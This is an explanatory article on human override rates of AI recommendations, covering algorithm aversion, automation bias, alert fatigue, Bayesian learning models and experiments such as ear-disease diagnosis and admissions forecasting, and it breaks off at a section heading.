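# How often people override AI recommendations, and how the rate changes as the AI improves and users gain experience

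## What an override is and how to count it

An override is a person's decision to reject or change what an AI system recommended or was about to do. Overrides can happen wherever a system is designed to let a person make the final decision, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a computer's diagnosis, or a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to delete a file. In this research, "AI" includes simple statistical formulas and the fixed rules behind a hospital's drug warnings, as well as neural networks and large language models. The override rate matters because designers rely on people to catch the system's errors, and because a needless override discards good advice.

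When a navigation app suggests a detour around a traffic jam, the driver can take it or stay on the usual road. The driver then learns how long the chosen road took, but not how long the other would have taken, and so may never find out whether the app was right. In other settings, the answer comes late or an expert has to supply it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for someone who, like the driver, receives a recommendation and can reject it.

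Overriding a wrong recommendation is a correct override, and overriding a right one is a mistaken override. If the person accepts a wrong recommendation, the AI's error passes into the final decision. Much of the literature calls these failures over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. Reliance here means what people do with a recommendation, while trust is an attitude towards the system. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues warn in *Under what influence* (2026) against inferring one from the other, since users may trust a system and still go against it because the task is complex or because they feel sure of the answer.

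Familiarity is a user's experience with one system, which researchers measure in cases, sessions or months. An explanation is any information given with a recommendation about why the system made it or how reliable it is, even if it is only a confidence figure. A permission prompt is an AI agent's request for approval before it takes a single action. Refusing the request also counts as an override.

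### Algorithm aversion, automation bias and alert fatigue

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than humans do. For example, someone who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but many drivers would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had made the same mistake. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. Ignoring a bad algorithm is sensible, so it doesn't count as aversion. In all five of the paper's studies, the statistical model outperformed the human forecasters.

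Automation bias is the opposite failing: a person accepts an AI's output without enough checking, and its errors pass.

Alert fatigue occurs when a system interrupts people with so many unhelpful warnings that they dismiss them by habit. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety service, cites a hospital whose intensive care monitors produced more than 2 million alerts in one month, or 187 per patient per day. Most alerts in hospital software have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but they may then ignore the critical ones as well.

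Researchers have no settled way to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Studies often use the override rate as another proxy, but a high rate may only mean that the alerts deserved to be dismissed. Ray and colleagues would instead look for a lasting fall, from an established baseline, in how often clinicians respond appropriately. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two mechanisms that the term covers: overload, in which a clinician gets too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, and desensitisation, in which the clinician responds less and less to the same alert over time. The records of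 112 primary care clinicians were consistent with overload, and showed no desensitisation to newly introduced reminders.

Algorithm aversion and alert fatigue both raise the override rate, while automation bias lowers it. Alert fatigue and automation bias can both come from paying too little attention to the case, and the effect on the rate then depends on which response takes less effort. A clinician can often dismiss a drug warning with one click, so inattention produces more overrides. With a permission prompt, the quick click is usually the one that approves, so inattention produces fewer. An observer also can't tell a person's motive from a single decision. Campagner and colleagues list algorithm aversion among the biases that may lie behind a correct override, because someone who distrusts all algorithms will also reject bad advice.

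### Overrides as a share of what

The standard override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations shown. Some studies divide instead by the number of cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which can change the rate a good deal. An experiment on ear disease gives enough detail to compute both rates.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The main diagnosis had three options: chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The clinicians first worked unaided. Three months later they read the same photographs in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis on the screen but no explanation. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 photographs.

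The clinicians made 1,300 assessments. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and in 104 of those the clinician still rejected the AI's diagnosis the second time. The clinicians overrode the AI in 20.8% of disagreements, or 8% of all assessments.

| Clinicians | Assessments | First diagnosis differed from the AI's | AI rejected after disagreement | Share of disagreements | Share of all assessments |
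|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 300 | 76 | 26 | 34.2% | 8.7% |
| Senior residents (5) | 500 | 187 | 30 | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Junior residents (5) | 500 | 236 | 48 | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| All | 1,300 | 499 | 104 | 20.8% | 8.0% |

Which group overrides most depends on the denominator. The professors had by far the highest override rate as a share of disagreements, but the junior residents had a slightly higher rate as a share of all assessments, because they initially disagreed with the AI almost twice as often as the professors did.

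Even the 8% excludes another 33 assessments in which the clinician's first diagnosis was right and matched the AI's, but the second was wrong. Including these departures from the AI's recommendation brings the total to at least 137 overrides, or 10.5%. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same picture twice, months apart. Presumably, some overrides in any log also result from this inconsistency and don't reflect an opinion about the AI.

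The final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where clinicians accepted the AI's advice after disagreeing, and in 31.7% of the cases where they rejected it. The second figure is low more because clinicians rejected many correct recommendations than because they missed the AI's errors. The AI gave only five wrong answers, so the 13 clinicians had just 65 chances to override it correctly, and in 33 of those they initially disagreed and ended with the right diagnosis. Juniors did worst, with the right diagnosis after 8 of their 48 rejections. Automation bias may also have played a part, since clinicians changed 13 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing a different answer from the AI, and some professors changed a correct "neither" to a disease. The test was probably easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because the researchers had dropped every picture on which two specialists disagreed.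 All the clinicians also did the unaided round first, so practice may account for part of the change between rounds.

Counting only disagreements makes sense because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore use only problems on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The paper reports separately how often people switched to wrong advice and how often they refused right advice. Campagner and colleagues similarly criticize the simplest measure in the field, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, because it also credits the AI with decisions people would have made without it.

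Outside the laboratory, however, there is usually no independent first answer to compare with the recommendation, because most deployed systems show the recommendation together with the case. Schoeffer and colleagues add that asking for a first answer may change the behaviour under study, since people can become anchored to it. Override rates from hospital records and software logs are therefore mostly a share of all recommendations shown.

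The difference matters a great deal when measuring change over time. Suppose the clinicians in Seoul had kept rejecting the AI in 20.8% of disagreements, but had learned enough from it to disagree only half as often. Their override rate over all cases would have dropped from 8% to 4%, even though they were just as likely as before to defer to the AI when they disagreed with it.

When an AI recommends a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, people often move only part of the way towards it, which a count of overrides misses. In these cases researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's, divided by the distance between the two estimates. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 out of 40, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means full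 adoption. Some of the experiments with an improving AI report this measure.

### What the rate is made of

Every override is either of a right recommendation or of a wrong one, so the override rate over all cases breaks down into two parts:

override rate = P(AI right) × P(override if right) + P(AI wrong) × P(override if wrong)

P is a probability or, for a completed set of cases, a share. The first product gives the mistaken overrides, and the second gives the correct ones.

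Suppose an AI makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 70% of them. Its users override 210 of the 700 right recommendations (30%) and 180 of the 300 wrong ones (60%), so they have some ability to tell the two apart. The override rate is 39%, or 390 of 1,000. They accept the other 120 wrong recommendations.

Some months later the rate stands at 33%. At least three different histories could have produced that figure.

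Three different changes could each produce 330 overrides in 1,000 recommendations. The AI may have become 90% accurate while its users behaved as before, overriding 30% of the 900 right recommendations (270) and 60% of the 100 wrong ones (60), so that 40 errors pass. Or the AI may have stayed at 70% accuracy while its users became more discerning, overriding 15% of the 700 right recommendations (105) and 75% of the 300 wrong ones (225), so that 75 errors pass. Or the AI may have stayed the same while its users began to check less, still overriding 30% of the right recommendations (210) but only 40% of the wrong ones (120), so that 180 errors pass, up from 120 at the start.

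| Per 1,000 cases | Override rate | AI errors that pass | Mistaken overrides | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 39% | 120 | 210 | 670 |
| The AI improves | 33% | 40 | 270 | 690 |
| Users become more discerning | 33% | 75 | 105 | 820 |
| Users check less | 33% | 180 | 210 | 610 |

The last column assumes a choice between two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right answer. With three options, as in the ear study, a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

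The rate alone cannot show whether final decisions improved. It fell by the same six points in a case where they became much better and in a case where they became worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this distinction by defining one loss for following an AI too often or too rarely and another for failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

In the row for the improved AI, users accept the fewest wrong recommendations, but their final decisions are barely more accurate because they keep their old habits and now reject 270 correct recommendations. The AI alone would have been right 900 times, but with its users it is right 690 times. At an override rate of 33%, even the most skilled users would have done worse than this AI alone. Only 100 recommendations are wrong, so at most 100 overrides can help, and once the total passes 200, harmful overrides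 must outnumber helpful ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-option decisions, people can improve on the AI's accuracy only if they override less than twice as often as it errs. Someone who overrode every wrong recommendation and no right one would have an override rate equal to the AI's error rate. In the example, this ideal rate falls from 30% to 10% as the AI improves, while the actual rate falls only from 39% to 33% and so ends up further from the ideal.

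The override rate and the AI's accuracy are not enough to determine how accurate the final decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions, in which the AI is right on seven and a person overrides three. All ten final decisions are right if the person overrides the AI's three errors, but only four are right if all three overrides fall on correct recommendations. Final accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and would average 58% if the person overrode at random. Measuring it requires knowing the right answer in each case.

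*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) showed 240 people 16 used-car listings each and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI's advice was right on exactly 75%. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. Participants rejected about 28% of all the right advice and 39% of all the wrong advice, which is not much of a difference.

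The experiment also shows that a lower override rate can have mixed consequences. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode it in 35.1% of trials. The rate was 25.9% among those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. The AI was equally accurate for both groups, so a better AI cannot explain the gap. The second group followed both right and wrong advice more often. They accepted an AI error in 16.1% of trials, compared with 14.1% for the first group, though Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant differences across all the displays tested in how people handled wrong advice. Because most of the advice was good, the second group's final decisions were right more often, 66.9% of the time compared with 61.8%, but both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

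## Why a user might override early and stop later

Someone who starts working with an AI usually doesn't know how accurate it is. Overriding a good system can be sensible at first, and becomes a mistake only after the user has seen enough of its record. If this is why users override, the rate should fall with experience. But users may also override because they never find out whether the AI was right, because they have information that it lacks, or because they want to impress a manager, and experience doesn't weaken these causes in the same way. Users may also stop overriding simply because checking takes time.

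### Learning how accurate the AI is

Suppose a user working alone makes the right decision in 80% of cases, and knows this. The user follows the AI if they estimate its accuracy to be above 80%, and otherwise uses their own judgement. To estimate the AI's accuracy, the user starts with a guess and then counts how often the AI is right.

Bayesian statistics offers a standard way to combine the guess with the count. A Beta(a, b) distribution treats the guess as if the user had already seen the AI get *a* cases right and *b* cases wrong. With Beta(6, 4), the user starts as if the AI had been right in 6 cases out of 10, an estimated accuracy of 60%. After *n* real cases, of which the AI got *k* right, the estimate is:

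estimated accuracy = (6 + k) / (10 + n)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. On average, it will get 18 of the first 20 cases right, which brings the user's estimate of its accuracy to 24/30, or 80%, the same as the user's own. So the AI needs about 20 observed cases, on average, to match the user. With no errors it would need only 10, but each error takes four right answers to offset, and an error just after the user has switched to following the AI will bring back the overrides.

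A bad early impression takes much longer to undo. Suppose the user first saw 100 cases in which the AI was right only 70% of the time. The count is then 76 out of 110, or 69%. If the vendor replaces the AI with a version that is 90% accurate and the user keeps the same running count, the estimate reaches 80%, the user's own accuracy, only after about 120 more cases, at 184 out of 230. The new AI is better than the user from the start, so by deciding alone the user makes about 24 errors in those 120 cases, where the AI would have made 12.

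This delay happens because the user treats the old and new versions as one system. A user would need only about 20 cases if they knew about the update and went back to their original guess, or if they judged the AI only by its last 40 cases. With such a short memory, however, a run of bad luck could later make the user distrust a good AI.

The override rate doesn't track the user's belief closely. If each decision has two options, and the user and the AI err independently, they disagree in 38% of cases when the AI is 70% accurate and in 26% when it is 90% accurate. The user overrides in every disagreement until the switch, so the override rate drops from 38% to 26% on the day of the update, before the user has learned anything. It stays there for about 120 cases, then falls to zero. Across many users with different first guesses and different luck, the second drop would look like a gradual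 decline.

The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that users find out the right answer in every case, even after an override, and that all cases are equally hard. It leaves out the time spent checking and other people's opinions. It also assumes that users know their own accuracy, which makes a large difference. A user who is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 85% would need about 50 cases to stop overriding, and one who believes it is 88% would need about 140. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people give AI predictions too little weight, and that this is more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI.

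People also give some successes and failures more weight than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or hard. In laboratory experiments, they found that this habit distorts beliefs and can lead people to reject a useful system, because an AI that fails at something easy for a human may still be very accurate overall. If the user in the example counted one such failure as five ordinary errors, the AI would need 20 right answers to make up for it.

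How much a track record raises people's confidence also depends on whose it is. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human. An AI may therefore need a longer run of success than a human colleague to earn the same confidence.

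### When the right answer stays hidden

What a doctor learns about the AI depends on the doctor's own decisions. A doctor who overrides a recommendation to perform a biopsy will often never learn whether the patient needed one, while overriding a recommendation against a biopsy produces a laboratory result.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) modelled this problem mathematically. For each patient, a supervisor forms an opinion, receives a machine's recommendation and decides whether to order a biopsy. The supervisor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, but estimates the probability that it is better. They always make the choice that looks best for the current patient, so they never order a biopsy just to test the machine. They update their estimate only after a biopsy.

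When the supervisor and the machine disagree, the supervisor follows the machine's recommendation if fairly sure that the machine is better, and their own judgment if fairly sure that it is worse. A supervisor who is less sure which is better may perform a biopsy only when both call for it, or whenever either does, depending on the accuracy of each and the stakes.

Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients need a biopsy. A better machine would flag 90% of them and wrongly flag 10% of the other patients, while a worse machine would flag 70% of them and wrongly flag 20% of the others. The supervisor has the better machine and follows its recommendations without knowing which machine it is. Over 1,000 patients, biopsies confirm 45 of its alarms and show that 95 were false. The worse machine would give false alarms twice as often, so each false alarm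 halves the odds that this is the better one. A confirmed alarm raises those odds by only 29%, so the supervisor loses confidence in the better machine. The 855 patients it correctly cleared would have more than offset the false alarms, but without biopsies the supervisor learns nothing from them.

Once confidence in the machine has fallen far enough, the supervisor goes back to their own opinion. Some of the biopsies are now on patients the machine had cleared, so the supervisor starts to see that its all-clears are usually right, and confidence recovers. The supervisor then begins to follow the machine again, and false alarms accumulate again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the supervisor and few enough cases call for action, confidence rises and falls forever, so the supervisor never gives up on the machine but keeps overriding it. With the figures above,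 this happens when less than about 23% of patients need action.

A worse machine can produce the opposite failure. If most patients need a biopsy, most alarms turn out to be right, and a supervisor who follows the machine never sees the cases it missed. Depending on luck in the early cases, the supervisor may settle permanently on the false belief that the machine is better, and the override rate would then fall to zero.

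Both failures can occur without prejudice against machines, and de Véricourt and Gurkan show that they can also occur if the supervisor gives their own opinion somewhat more weight than it deserves. However, both depend on the assumption that the supervisor learns nothing from cases without a biopsy. In the example, the better machine raises 140 alarms per 1,000 patients and the worse one would raise 225, so a supervisor could tell them apart by counting alarms. De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a supervisor who always acted on their own opinion, while noting what the machine had recommended, would eventually learn the truth about the machine. This supports running a new system in the background before anyone relies on it. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary for general readers, Gurkan recommends learning from a machine's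 advice constantly, not just selectively.

### Information the AI lacks

Some overrides are right no matter how good the AI becomes, because the user knows something relevant that isn't in the AI's data. For example, a student may have told a college adviser that a parent has fallen ill, while the algorithm has only the student's grades. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines whether and how advisers use such information in a real deployment of algorithm-assisted advising.

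Suppose an AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and the user can spot 30 of those errors using information the AI lacks. A new version makes only 100 errors, but it still lacks that information, so those 30 remain. The user should keep overriding in those 30 cases, which are 3% of the total. Those overrides now correct almost a third of the AI's errors, up from a tenth. An override rate that levels off above zero may therefore be a good sign, and pressing users to lower it further would make decisions worse. The rate should fall below 3% only if the AI gains access to the information.

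People are not very good at recognizing when their own information is more valuable than the algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people often rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable. Anyone who gives an algorithm roughly the same weight in every case would make both mistakes. So even users with useful information will still make some mistaken overrides after long experience.

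### Overriding to look skilled

A worker who always agrees with the algorithm may look replaceable. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that this concern can lead rational people to override good advice. In the model, a worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur, using private information and an algorithm's forecast. High-skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and low-skilled workers are less accurate, but only the workers know their own skill level. The manager sees both forecasts and then the outcome, and the worker wants to convince the manager that they are high-skilled.

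The firm would do best if low-skilled workers always followed the algorithm and high-skilled workers always used their own information. But then only high-skilled workers would override, so any override would prove high skill, even if the forecast turned out wrong. A low-skilled worker could therefore look highly skilled just by disagreeing with the algorithm.

Low-skilled workers therefore start to override, but only when their own information conflicts with the algorithm's forecast, since that is when an override is least likely to be wrong. As more of them override, an override becomes a weaker sign of skill, and the manager pays more attention to whether it was right. Eventually a low-skilled worker can expect to look equally good either way, and so follows the algorithm in some disagreements and overrides it in others. Without an algorithm, workers could impress the manager only by being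 accurate, so the problem would not arise.

In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skilled workers 62%. Low-skilled workers follow the algorithm only 1.5% of the time when the two disagree. Averaged over both kinds of worker, forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone and 61% if all workers put the firm's interests first.

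A better algorithm reduces this kind of overriding for two reasons. Overriding it is more likely to end in an error, and high-skilled workers disagree with it less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill. For example, if low-skilled workers are right 60% of the time and high-skilled workers 90%, Weitzner's equations imply that raising the algorithm's accuracy from 70% to 85% cuts the low-skilled workers' override rate from about 78% to 46% of disagreements. Across all workers and cases, the override rate falls from about 35% to 21%.

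The model covers only a single forecast, and Weitzner expects the problem to be small where decisions are frequent, because the manager would soon learn how skilled each worker is. The firm could hide the algorithm's forecast from the manager, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and the manager would lose one way to tell who is skilled. A guaranteed wage would remove the motive, though it might attract mostly low-skilled workers.

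Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people override AI more when someone is watching. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". The freelancers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and, if it differed, could keep their answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited to repeat it at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

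Almog randomly assigned the workers to three groups. In the private group, the specialist would see only how many of a worker's final answers were right. In the public group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group had the same conditions as the public group, but these workers also learned that the specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI.

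| | Private | Both public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Overrode the AI, share of disagreements | 36% | 44% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The additional overrides were not well chosen. Workers in the public groups spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. When Almog simulated the private group's results with a random 14% of its switches undone, the benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the level in the public groups. The effect was stable over the 50 images. The assurances about workers' records made no difference, which counts somewhat against Weitzner's expectation that the motive will fade once a manager knows a worker's quality, although a short message is a poor substitute for months of working together.

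The workers were probably right to expect a penalty. Almog later asked 93 of them to score other workers' profiles, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the workers they scored highly. On average, they deducted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. Workers apparently feared most that they would seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. When they chose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback, 26% of those who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI picked such confidence, compared with 12% of the private group.

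But reputation accounts for only a small part of the overriding in this experiment. Workers whose use of the AI was private overrode it in 36% of disagreements, and being observed added 8 percentage points. Weitzner's reasoning doesn't fully apply here either, because it requires some workers to be more accurate than the algorithm, and none of Almog's workers were when working alone.

### When checking stops paying

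Finding an error usually means checking for it, which takes time. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the user would save by catching it, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes one minute, always finds an error if there is one, and saves 20 minutes of later repairs when it does. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time.

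At an error rate of 10%, checking 100 recommendations takes 100 minutes and saves 200. If the AI improves and its error rate falls to 4%, the same checks save only 80 minutes, so a sensible user stops checking. The override rate then falls from 10% to zero, even though 4% of the recommendations are still wrong. The better AI leads to more errors in the final work, because the user used to catch every error and no longer checks, but the user spends less time overall.

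Experience also makes checking less worthwhile, even if the AI stays the same. A new user doesn't know the AI's error rate, so early checks help estimate it as well as catch mistakes. Once the user has a good estimate, there is less reason to check. Programmers who come to approve a coding agent's actions without reading them may have decided that checking is no longer worth the effort. But a user who has stopped checking won't notice if an update makes the AI worse.

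Whether users are right to stop checking depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. If an undetected error wastes ten hours instead of 20 minutes, a one-minute check saves time on average unless errors are rarer than one in 600. A user who saves the minute while someone else loses the ten hours will stop checking too soon. Time pressure also seems to matter. *Discretion in the Loop* cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly and when the algorithms are better than humans on average.

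Users can check only some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. The override rate among the cases people still see could then rise simply because the easy ones have been automated.

### A test of the learning model

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation when they don't know the process that produces it (the "data-generating process", or DGP). Each of 377 participants in the United States saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Reputation and outside information can explain little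 of their behavior, since participants had no employer to impress and the AI used the same photographs.

The AI judged 76% of the photographs correctly. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, and the AI did better than 98% of participants. Half the participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. The other half were told its overall accuracy, that it did better than most humans, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. According to the learning model, the informed group should have followed the AI from the start.

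Neither accuracy nor the pattern of revision changed clearly over the 160 rounds. The two groups revised their answers similarly and were about equally accurate. Across both groups, participants left their first answer unchanged in 78.6% of rounds. Many of these were not overrides, because a recommendation that matches the first answer gives little reason to change it. But final answers were on the right side only 66% of the time, ten percentage points below the AI.

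The lack of change over time is only weak evidence against the learning model, because participants weren't told the person's true age between rounds and so had no successes and failures to count. The accuracy information is a better test because it gave participants the figure they would otherwise have had to work out from experience. At the end, those who had received it estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% in the other group. Even 68% was higher than participants' own accuracy, so a participant who knew both figures would have followed the AI whenever they disagreed with it.

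The results supported one part of the learning model. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, by about 3.4 percentage points for every 10 points of estimated accuracy, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave them less. This suggests that beliefs about accuracy affect reliance, but that a published accuracy figure hardly changes those beliefs.

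Participants also revised their answers by the wrong amounts. The AI displayed "More likely Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under 21. By Bayes' rule, this recommendation should multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by 2.75, provided that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's. A participant whose first answer was 45% should move to about 69%, but those who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 percentage points. Participants who were almost sure that the person was under 21, with an average first answer of 2.5%, moved to 32% on average when they should have moved to about 7%.

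Kovach and colleagues compared three formulas for this behaviour. A flexible version of Bayes' rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in participants' revisions, while two formulas that don't require knowing the AI's accuracy each captured more than 90%. In one of these, people keep an answer that already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards the nearest answer that does. The Bayesian formula was still the best of the three for 38% of participants. The counting model is therefore a better benchmark for what users should do than a description of what most users will do.

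### Predictions for the override rate

Several of these causes can act at once, along with others such as shop managers' attachment to old pricing habits and judges' fear of blame. The table shows how each would affect the override rate on its own.

| Model | As the user gains experience | When the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes | Falls to near zero once the AI's record looks better than the user's own | Falls at once because there are fewer disagreements, then again after a delay |
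| Missing feedback | May rise and fall indefinitely, or reach zero with a bad AI | May stay too high, because the user doesn't see many of the AI's successes |
| Information the AI lacks | Levels off above zero | Falls, but not below the share of cases in which the user knows better |
| Reputation | Stays up while others judge the user by it, and may fade as they learn the user's skill | Falls |
| Cost of checking | Falls once the user has found that errors are rare | Falls, possibly to zero while errors remain |

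## Experiments on first use, visible errors and growing experience

If people override a good AI because they don't yet know how accurate it is, seeing its record should make them follow it more. Several experiments have tested this with an AI whose quality stays the same, so that any change in how much it is used comes from the participants. Many of these experiments measure something slightly different from overrides, such as whether participants choose in advance to use the AI, or whether they ask to see its advice.

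### Choosing an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues worked with statistical models that were more accurate than people but far from perfect. In their first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They predicted real students' class percentiles from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results. A second group made its own 15 predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

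People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same happened in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, on ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and in a laboratory study of 354 people who chose between the model and another participant. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in those about airline passengers. Across all the studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's results, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Those 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model.

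The size of the effect varied considerably across studies. The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no variables are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The published test statistics imply a phi of 0.38 between seeing both records and rejecting the model in the first study, 0.23 when the rival was another participant, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. Among people who had seen the model win, the figures drop to 0.29, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.11, in the same order, and the 0.09 is not statistically significant. The effect was therefore weakest in the airline studies, where the model had its largest lead, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

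Part of the explanation is that people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline study, those who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and managed about 2. The practice round should have been disappointing on both counts. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

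Beliefs about average accuracy can't fully explain why people reject a model's forecasts. In the same airline study, people who had seen both records estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. They overestimated the model's error, which was 4.4, but still knew it was the better forecaster. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. The learning model in which a user follows the AI as soon as it looks slightly more accurate therefore overestimates how often people follow the AI.

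### First use, before any errors

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people start out favouring algorithms. They gave participants identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could revise their answer. Some were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the rest that it was the average of other people's estimates. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people.

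| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, labelled as an algorithm's | Weight of advice, labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The same photograph, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A song's next position in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

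The differences in the photograph and dating tasks are moderate, at a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The dating result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, and on average they expected a difference of 0.14 in favor of the human label.

The two sets of results are consistent because Logg and colleagues measured reliance before participants had seen any errors. They also repeated the airline task with 403 people who had to choose before seeing any predictions; 88% preferred the algorithm to another participant, and 66% preferred it to themselves. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results either favoured the algorithm or were indifferent. So most lay people seem willing to start with an algorithm, and become less willing once they see its mistakes. The 66% figure is more relevant to overrides, because someone who can override an AI is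 usually comparing it with their own judgement.

People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, some read that an estimate came from an algorithm that used the guesses of 314 people, and others that it came from one person chosen at random. To be as accurate as possible, they should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) and moved halfway towards the single person's (a weight of 0.5). Their actual weights were 0.34 and 0.24. They showed algorithm aversion because the algorithm's weight, though higher than the person's, was much further below the ideal.

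Experienced professionals took less advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. Both groups judged the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. This is weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because the groups also differed in age and sex, and the advice on one of the three events was badly wrong. But it suggests that professionals may override an AI often simply because they discount advice from any source.

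### Being allowed to adjust the AI's answer

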